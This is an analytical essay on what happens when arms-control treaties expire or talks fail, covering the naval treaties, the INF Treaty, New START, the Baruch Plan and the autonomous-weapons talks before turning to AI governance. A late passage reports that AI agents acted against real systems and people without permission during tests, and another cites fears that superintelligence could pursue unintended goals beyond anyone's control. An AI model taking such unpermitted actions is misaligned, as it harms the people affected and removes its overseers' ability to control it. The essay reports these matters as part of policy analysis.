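Inspections have not ended secret cheating on chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile for destruction, but investigators from the treaty's organisation later found its air force responsible for chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. The investigators had the authority to collect evidence and name the attacker, which nobody had under the Biological Weapons Convention when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk.

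## What happens after a treaty collapses or expires

The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly breaking it. Other governments end their cooperation openly, by giving notice or letting a treaty run out. Critics worry that ending cooperation this way can leave states worse off than if they had never cooperated.

Former partners may trust each other less than before and rush to rearm, each expecting the other to do the same. Capacity may also have built up while the treaty restricted its use, and states can use this overhang all at once when the restriction ends. A government that planned to leave may have a head start. North Korea, for example, built facilities for making plutonium while it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Defenders of treaties answer that years of restraint, destroyed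 weapons and the habit of admitting inspectors are worth having even if the treaty does not last.

An overhang alone is less harmful than it might seem. Suppose a treaty limits two rivals to 1,500 deployed warheads each, each keeps another 700 in storage, and without the treaty each would have deployed all 2,200. If they load the stored warheads when the treaty ends, they only reach the number they would have deployed anyway. The danger is that adding 700 warheads in a few months may look like preparation for war, whereas adding them over fifteen years may look like modernisation.

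A few years of higher risk after a treaty collapses can outweigh many years of lower risk under it. Suppose the chance of war is 1 per cent a year without a treaty, and a treaty halves it for ten years. That reduces the total risk by about 5 percentage points. If the chance jumps to 3 per cent a year for two years after the collapse before returning to 1 per cent, the total risk rises by about 4 points, so the treaty was still worth making. If the jump lasts three years, it adds about 6 points, and the rivals would have been safer without the treaty.

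A treaty's exit terms affect who is ready when its limits end. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a fixed end date lets anyone who expects no renewal prepare in advance. A long notice period gives the other parties time to respond to a withdrawal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, while New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, required three months.

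### The naval treaties

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning new battleships that they could hardly afford. According to a U.S. Navy history, the victorious powers wanted to avoid an arms race mainly because of the cost. In February 1922 the three signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and stopped nearly all building of new ones for ten years. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3.

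| Limit | United States | Britain | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships, tons (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers, tons (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Heavy cruisers, number (1930) | 18 | 15 | 12 | None agreed | None agreed |

The United States agreed to scrap or cancel thirty battleships, according to America's Best History. Thirteen of these capital ships were under construction, of which it scrapped eleven and converted two into aircraft carriers. Japan also converted two unfinished capital ships, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The political scientist Hedley Bull urged Cold War negotiators to learn from such unexpected results, because limits on big-gun ships had encouraged navies to work on alternatives.

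Navies could also turn to cruisers, which the treaty limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each but not in number. Navies soon treated the maximum size as the standard, and a 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a limit to their number. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The three powers also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936 and took nine more capital ships out of service.

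Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits on fleet size in the Washington and first London treaties ended two years later. Japan walked out of a conference in London in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France then signed a second London treaty, which limited the size of ships but not their number. The treaty let them build bigger ships if countries outside it did, and by the middle of 1938 they had raised the limit for battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons.

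The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* states that the powers respected the limits and did not resume building battleships until the mid-1930s. This is compatible with the compliance problems that Downs and colleagues describe, since Japan kept to its battleship limit but built some cruisers heavier than the treaty allowed.

In the race that followed, all three powers began building new battleships within a year of each other. Britain started two in January 1937. The United States started its first in October, and Japan began the *Yamato* eight days later. At about 64,000 tons, the *Yamato* was far larger than its rivals. Japan had been designing it since 1934, before giving notice that it would leave the treaty, but the two years' notice gave the other powers time to prepare too. Japan's head start mattered less than the difference in industrial capacity. In 1940 Congress voted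 to enlarge the US fleet by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match.

### Whether the limits helped Japan

The limits arguably helped Japan, partly because of that difference in industry. The head of its delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a treaty would also hold back the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Isoroku Yamamoto, the admiral who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, wanted Japan to stay in the treaty because he believed the United States could outbuild Japan by much more than five to three. The powers also agreed not to add fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, which made it harder for the American fleet to fight near Japan.

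The United States did not build all the ships the treaties allowed, and Congress did not authorise a fleet of full treaty size until 1934. The limits therefore cannot directly explain why the navy was smaller than they allowed. The treaties might have had an indirect effect by persuading Congress that the country was safe, but Congress had already wanted to spend less before there was a treaty. It voted overwhelmingly for a resolution calling for naval talks, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

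Britain was cutting back too. In 1919 it told its armed forces to budget on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons*, concludes that the treaty followed a political direction that the United States, Britain and Japan had already chosen. If so, the three governments would have cancelled some of the ships anyway, and the treaty saved less money than its supporters suppose and weakened the democracies less than its critics suppose.

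The treaty probably still saved a good deal of money. The United States had already spent heavily on its unfinished ships, but navies are reluctant to abandon half-built ships while their rivals keep building. The agreement let all three navies stop at once. Some of the savings went on cruisers and carriers, but the pause in battleship building lasted well over a decade. According to the Libertarian Institute's *Jumpstarting the Reputation of Interwar Diplomacy* (2025), the naval historian John Jordan makes a strong case that the treaty was very effective within its limited aims and served all five powers fairly well.

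It is harder to tell whether the treaty delayed war. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), written two months after the signing, suggests that less naval competition might save Japan from ruin, or from going to war prematurely to justify its naval spending. The three main naval powers stayed at peace with one another throughout the treaty years, but none had a strong reason to fight in the 1920s, when Japan's civilian governments generally wanted good relations with the West.

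The treaties also angered many Japanese admirals, who believed they needed at least 70 per cent of American strength and saw 60 per cent as an insult. When Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the 1930 treaty over the objections of the naval staff, his opponents accused him of usurping the emperor's authority over the armed forces. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the next year. Officers who opposed the treaties then gained control of the navy.

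Japanese nationalists' resentment of the naval treaties is the best evidence that the treaties did lasting harm, but the treaties were only one of the nationalists' complaints. The Depression discredited Japan's civilian governments, and the army, which the treaties did not limit, seized Manchuria in 1931.

The naval building race that followed the end of the limits may have brought war sooner. Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944, which gave them a reason to attack soon. The American oil embargo of 1941 gave them another. Japan could have faced a similar decline in relative strength without any treaty, because American industry would still have been much larger than its own.

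### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many could reach their targets within minutes, leaving leaders little time to find out whether a warning was false. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet, with inspectors watching.

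The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating (The Washington Times, 2026). American officials said Russia had already deployed a banned cruise missile. They also complained that the treaty did not cover China, which had built a large force of missiles in the same range. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile the treaty had banned.

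Russia promised not to deploy such missiles in any region where the United States had not done so first. The American accusation made this promise hard to believe, and it did not stop Russia from firing a new intermediate-range missile at Ukraine in November 2024. By then the United States had sent a launcher for missiles in the banned range to the Philippines. In August 2025 Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by the promise, citing American deployments.

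The violator had a head start when the treaty ended, but the treaty's main achievement, the destruction of 2,692 missiles, remained. The two sides would have to build new missiles to replace them. Warheads in storage are different because governments can put them back on existing missiles.

### The end of New START

New START entered into force in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers, whether in use or not. The earlier START treaty had assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two sides instead exchanged lists of the warheads on individual missiles under New START, and inspectors could choose a missile to check at short notice.

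Under New START, each side made up to 18 inspections a year. They also exchanged about 2,000 notifications a year and a full set of data every six months, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. A joint commission met to settle problems. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* that all the nuclear arms control treaties had such a body.

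Most verification under New START had stopped before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over American support for Ukraine and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. A commentary from the Russian International Affairs Council describes the treaty in its last years as little more than a good-faith commitment to respect its limits.

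That commitment still seems to have had some effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US State Department found that Russia did not go far above the limits after the suspension, though it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024. The United States based that assessment on satellites and other intelligence, so it still had some information about Russian forces after inspections ended. But it is hard to tell how many warheads are inside a missile using these methods.

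Russia offered in September 2025 to observe New START's limits for another year, without verification, if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump said it sounded like a good idea but did not reply before the treaty expired. Two days after it expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By the end of those six months, the two countries were not discussing a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that Trump had turned down the Russian offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted a new kind of arms control that included China.

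Both sides can now add warheads, though at very different speeds. The table gives the Federation of American Scientists' estimates.

| Force | Warheads the United States could add | Warheads Russia could add | How fast the United States could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | About 400 | About 400 | Slowly, with some steps taking years |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 | 200 to 300 | Many months |
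| Bombers | Up to 800 | Hundreds | Days or weeks |

If each side loaded as many warheads as it could, both deployed arsenals could nearly double, although the Federation of American Scientists considers that very unlikely. New START's limits had the least effect on bombers, because the treaty counted each one as a single warhead however many it could carry.

The United States has prepared to expand its forces. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million towards reopening submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with the treaty, and allowed work to begin from March 2026. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, complained that Washington was ready to load stored warheads and convert some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, but acknowledged that it had not announced an increase, according to Mamrov (2026), in *Гатилов*. In October Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading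 Nuclear Warheads*, was still urging the administration to load extra warheads.

The US Air Force may also buy land for 120 new silos (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The silos are part of a new plan for housing its next land-based missile, so they do not by themselves mean a larger force. Russia's warhead numbers are harder to follow because Russia stopped reporting them in 2023.

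Some older arrangements have survived. In June, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that agreements on missile launches and large strategic exercises remained in place and that the hotlines still worked (Kunitsyna, *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*). States can keep these arrangements without agreeing on how many weapons each may have.

In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply. But China's statement before the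 meeting left out its usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate.

### The same dates without the treaties

A collapse looks worst beside the treaty's best years. The last column of the table gives the no-treaty baseline for the same date.

| Treaty | Best years | After it ended | Same date without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | No new American or Japanese battleships from 1922 to 1936 | A building race by late 1937 | Probably larger fleets and an earlier race |
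| INF Treaty | A whole class of missiles gone by 1991 | No limits in 2026, and some new missiles | No limits, and probably more old missiles or their replacements |
| New START | Both sides within the limits and open to inspection in 2018 | No limits or inspections in 2026 | No limits or inspections, and probably more warheads |

Without the naval treaties, the United States would probably have finished at least some of the ships it was building, and Japan would have built what it could afford in response. Japan's invasion of Manchuria would then have given both countries a reason to start more battleships in the early 1930s. The treaties therefore do not seem to have left the world more heavily armed in 1937. Japanese politics might have been calmer without the argument over treaty ratios, but an American fleet twice the size of Japan's could have caused just as much resentment.

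The missile treaty had a smaller lasting effect than the number of missiles destroyed would imply. In 1991 the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty, and they might have done the same with many of the intermediate-range missiles. If so, the treaty's clearest benefit was removing those missiles a few years sooner, during the Cold War. It also kept both sides from openly building replacements for three decades.

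New START's own data give a rough baseline. Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads in February 2011, when the treaty began, so it was already below the limit of 1,550. Its count rose to 1,796 in 2016, then fell to 1,444 by the February 2018 deadline for meeting the limit. Some of that fall would have happened anyway as Russia retired old missiles, but without a treaty it would have had less reason to get below 1,550. Inspections under the previous treaty had ended in December 2009, and without New START the two sides would probably have gone the following decade without any.

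So far, none of the three endings has clearly left states more heavily armed than they would have been without the treaty. The effect on trust is harder to judge. Costlow argues that politics generally drives arms control rather than the reverse, and the order of recent events supports this, since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and suspended New START a year later. Broken treaties can still make it harder to win support for new ones. In 2023, Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee called the extension of New START naive because, they said, Russia could not be trusted.

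The end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty led Russia to abandon another arms treaty, but it did not stop Russia and the United States from signing a new one. The United States left the treaty in June 2002, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a warhead treaty that had not yet entered into force. But three weeks earlier, when both countries already knew that the United States was leaving, they had signed a different treaty reducing warheads, probably because their relations were still fairly good.

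The assessment of New START could still change, because neither side is known to have used most of its spare capacity to deploy more warheads. If both add warheads slowly, they may only approach the numbers they would have reached had the treaty never existed. If they load hundreds within weeks during a crisis, each could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack, and without the treaty's notifications they would have fewer ways to discover the mistake.

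## What happens when talks end without a treaty

Governments that fail to agree on a treaty still have to deal with the problem. They may race each other, hold back, pass national laws or settle for a narrower deal years later, so "no treaty" can mean very different things. One well-documented case is the 1946 debate between governments over international control of atomic energy, when only the United States had the bomb.

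### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 the US State Department released the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, much of it the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. It proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants. The report rejected a simple ban policed by inspectors because a reactor built for power can also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have had to judge what its owners intended. Under the proposal, a government caught running such a plant would be in breach, whatever it claimed the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and could seize the plants on theirs.

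President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch did so on 14 June. He added that violators should face "condign punishment" and that no great power should be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of its existing ones until the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons, and the United States would have to destroy its bombs within three months after the convention took effect. Each state would punish violations under its own laws, talks on international control would come later, and the veto would stay.

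Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign experts and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the United States to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. His commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, asked whether Americans would have welcomed a plan like Baruch's if only the Soviet Union had bombs.

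The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go further without Soviet agreement, and by 1949 the talks had petered out. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August, though American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads | Countries that had tested a bomb |
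|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 | 2 |
| 1963, Limited Test Ban Treaty | About 28,000 | About 4,000 | 4 |
| 1968, Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 30,000 | About 9,000 | 5 |

The American figures are official numbers that the government later declassified, and the Soviet figures are researchers' estimates. The failure of the 1946 talks caused only the part of this increase that an achievable treaty would have prevented.

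A later chance came in 1952, when a panel of State Department advisers that included Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first hydrogen bomb test and seeking an agreement that nobody would test one. Such an agreement would have needed no inspectors, because other countries could detect such a large explosion from far away. The United States went ahead with the test that November, and the Soviet Union tested its own thermonuclear device the following August. The panel's idea might have failed too, but it avoided the problem of inspectors' access, which had helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

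### Whether an unreliable control plan would have been safer

Historians disagree about how close the two sides were to a deal. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes that Joseph Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered. Stalin had ordered an all-out programme in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Barton Bernstein, in *The Quest for Security* (1974), assigns responsibility more evenly, arguing that neither government would take the risks the other required. Both could be right, since a more generous American offer might have been worth making and still have failed.

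If Stalin had signed an agreement and then cheated, the world might still have been safer than without one. The United States had little to give up in 1946, since it had about nine bombs, few of them ready for use, and its scientists would still have known how to make more. The Soviet programme needed mines, reactors and whole closed towns, which would have been hard to hide from an authority with staff in the country. Even a delay of a few years might have helped, because Stalin died in 1953 and his successors were somewhat easier to negotiate with.

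On the other hand, Western governments relied on the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe. Soviet spies had already obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, so a secret programme could have moved quickly. If the Soviet Union had built five bombs while America had none, it might have tried blackmail. Exposing the cheating would also have been dangerous, because Baruch's plan would have committed the UN to punishing a great power. Dean Acheson, who oversaw the original report, thought the veto clause pointless because punishing the Soviet Union would have meant war with or without a veto.

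The answer depends on how likely cheating was and how soon others would have noticed. Suppose the chance of nuclear war over ten years was 5 per cent without a treaty, 1 per cent with a plan that both sides kept, and 10 per cent if one side cheated unnoticed. If h is the chance that both sides keep the plan, signing reduces the risk only if

h + 10(1 − h) < 5

which requires h to be above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. If early warning cut the risk after cheating from 10 to 6 per cent, h would need to be only above 20 per cent.

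If Holloway is right about Stalin, 56 per cent is far too optimistic, and even 20 per cent may be too. Gromyko's convention, which at first had no means of detecting cheating, would therefore probably have been more dangerous than no treaty. Baruch's plan might have been safer than no treaty even with a dishonest partner, but the intrusive access that made it safer also made Stalin less likely to accept it. An unreliable plan that the Soviet Union would sign was probably not worth having in 1946.

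### Problems that never received a treaty

Researchers have studied existing treaties much more than missing ones. Radoslav Dimitrov, Detlef Sprinz and colleagues tried to correct this in *International Nonregimes* (2007). They use "nonregime" for a policy area where states have no multilateral agreement, either because talks failed or because nobody attempted them.

Part of their argument is that studying only successful talks can mislead researchers about what produces treaties. Suppose scientists agreed about the problem in nine out of ten cases where governments made a treaty. If scientists also agreed in nine out of ten cases where governments made none, the first figure is not evidence that scientific agreement produces treaties.

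Coral reefs are an example from Dimitrov's other work. Scientists knew that reefs around the world were declining, but had much less evidence that damage to one country's reefs harmed other countries. Governments therefore had little reason to bargain over one another's reefs, and in the 1990s they set up a voluntary partnership instead of a treaty. Dimitrov found a similar gap in what scientists knew about forests.

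Nonregimes, or problems that no treaty covers, are a poor guide to how much harm the lack of a treaty does. Some have no treaty because countries can manage them alone, which would make doing without one look harmless. Others are too hard to settle, and judging by those would make the lack of a treaty look disastrous. A fair comparison needs similarly difficult problems with and without treaties, which are hard to find.

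Short-range nuclear weapons allow a closer comparison between having a treaty and having none, because the United States and the Soviet Union had treaties on their long-range weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. The START treaty on long-range weapons, by contrast, had taken nine years to negotiate. But the 1991 promises included no inspections, so the United States could never confirm that Moscow had kept all of them. Researchers think Russia still has well over a thousand short-range weapons, compared with about 200 American ones.

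### What can take the place of a treaty

Unilateral restraint worked in 1991 because the American and Soviet governments both wanted to be rid of their small nuclear weapons. Gorbachev's hold on his country was weakening, and neither side wanted these weapons scattered across a collapsing state. The United States has also kept to its 1969 renunciation of germ weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly went on developing them.

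Restraint is less secure when a government still wants what it is giving up. In November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they discussed a ban. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever made. It had prepared in secret, and the United States was not ready to match it. The informal pause had the same effects that critics of arms control attribute to treaties, making democracies complacent and giving a cheat a head start.

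Tacit understandings depend on each side being able to see what the other does, as it can with satellites but not with a secret laboratory. The Soviet Union at first condemned American spy satellites as illegal, then dropped its objections in 1963, by which time it had satellites of its own. Each side could threaten to attack the other's satellites in retaliation, and both wanted the photographs. The arms treaties of 1972 turned this tolerance into a formal promise not to interfere.

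Nuclear deterrence became the main substitute for the failed Baruch Plan. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, which supporters of deterrence count as a success. But John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. The absence of nuclear war does not prove that deterrence was safe, because even a 1 per cent chance of war each year from 1946 to 1963 would have left an 84 per cent chance of avoiding one.

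National laws can restrain people even when governments cannot agree. UN talks on a treaty against human cloning failed because some governments wanted to ban only reproductive cloning, which aims to produce a baby, while others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Dozens of countries have banned reproductive cloning under their own laws, and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. The danger of the procedure and the low demand for it have also helped.

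A national law works less well when other countries badly want what it restricts. While the UN was discussing Baruch's plan, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the US government from sharing bomb secrets, even with Britain, which had helped make the first bombs. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952.

Small groups of states can often agree faster than the whole UN. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks of talks in Moscow in 1963, after years of failure in larger meetings. In 1987 seven Western governments agreed to restrict exports of missile technology. An agreement like this works only while its members control the supply. It helped to stop Argentina's Condor missile, which relied on foreign parts, but it could not stop North Korea from building missiles and selling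 them abroad.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a UN definition of these weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. The convention has separate protocols for particular weapons, including the weak landmine protocol of 1996.

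The convention's parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Even so, in 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before an arms race began. No army had come to depend on those lasers, whereas major powers expect far more from autonomous weapons.

In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the group's text a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then suggested finishing the talks by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI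 weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

The decision fell to a review conference in Geneva that began on 16 November 2026. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Magnus Løvold, who works for a group that supports a treaty, describes how the text shrank.

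| Stage | What the draft would have had states do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

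The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Russia and the United States can veto that decision too.

Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. The United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to diplomats' interviews with Politico, cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Supporters of a treaty replied that the laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. A legal adviser to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander stays responsible for an attack because nobody can hold a machine accountable. That principle already exists, but a treaty could specify how much control a commander must have to exercise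 that responsibility.

### What the Geneva compromise is worth

Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty, according to the Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners were harsher, and one called the deal a "nothing burger".

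The governments that wanted a treaty could accept this text or leave with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued that leaving with "empty hands" would be terrible for the world (The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*, 2026). Løvold said in the same report that the draft seemed designed to trap the talks in a broken process for years.

Løvold's warning resembles Dimitrov's argument about the UN Forum on Forests, which governments could point to when they wanted to avoid making policy. The experts' group has no power to make rules, and opponents can now answer demands for a treaty by saying that talks are under way. But the group has a deadline and a text to work on, which the Forum lacked, and restarting the work after an open failure might have been harder. The compromise is probably a little better than no decision if treaty supporters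 treat 2028 as a final deadline, but it is worse if they wait until then and accept another extension.

Countries that want a treaty could also leave the talks and negotiate one elsewhere. The countries that banned landmines did this after a consensus process disappointed them. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. But a country that voted for the resolution might not sign a treaty, because giving up autonomous weapons could leave it facing an enemy that has them.

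A treaty on autonomous weapons without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the main producers. It could still restrict what its members buy and make the weapons less respectable. It could also mean that some countries hold back while others do not, because a drone that waits for a human decision may differ from one that does not only in its software, which other countries would find very hard to check.

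### How the weapons spread during the talks

Weapons with some autonomy existed before the talks began. In the 1980s Israel developed the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. In 2021 UN investigators reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator, though it is unclear whether any of them chose a target by itself.

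The war in Ukraine then gave armies a strong reason to want more autonomous weapons. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so both sides fitted drones with software that can follow a target at the end of the flight. A human usually picks the target, but the step from following a target to choosing one is fairly small. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the Geneva conference.

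According to ABC News, activists say drones that strike on their own have already been used in a few places, but armies have not yet deployed them widely. NPR reports that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, according to UN figures. Humans still control most such drones remotely, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prevented most of those deaths. The stronger argument for acting soon is about future use. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for binding rules, told NPR that criminals and other private groups can buy or even build some autonomous weapons.

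Delay also changes who would oppose a ban. By 2028 more armies will have trained with autonomous weapons and more companies will be selling them. By contrast, governments condemned gas before armies got used to it. An early ban can still fail, as the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons did.

Existing rules and deterrence do only part of what a treaty would do. The laws of war still forbid attacks on civilians. In 2012 the US Defense Department adopted a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not, and it has no inspectors. Deterrence may discourage one army from using these weapons against another, but it offers little protection against a criminal group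 that nobody can identify.

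## Which failure would be worse for advanced AI

The talks on autonomous weapons cover only one use of AI. Many researchers worry more about general-purpose models, which people use for anything from writing software to studying viruses. No treaty limits how capable these models may become, so any claim about what a failed AI treaty would do is a forecast that depends on what governments and companies would do without a treaty.

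### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention sets no specific duties for general-purpose models. It does not apply to national defence or to most research on systems not yet in use. A party could therefore let a company train a far more powerful model than today's without breaking the convention.

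China took no part in negotiating the text. Eleven states from outside the Council did, but none of them came from Africa or from South, Southeast or mainland East Asia (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

National rules do little to fill the gap. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including the European Union, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the bodies that evaluate models lack the power to act on what they find, which makes them close to what Dimitrov calls empty institutions.

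Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so an agreement between those two governments would matter most. In September 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese summary describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits (China Military, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

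Some events might already qualify. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, and two leading developers reported that AI agents had acted against real systems and people without permission during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A useful channel would need a rule on whether one government must tell the other about such events.

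Shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue there would include sharing methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting, he announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how this will work.

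Trump rejected global AI regulation and warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. The November talks produced a principle about military operations but no limit on AI models.

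### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for such a limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. They fear that such a system would pursue goals its makers did not intend and that nobody could stop it.

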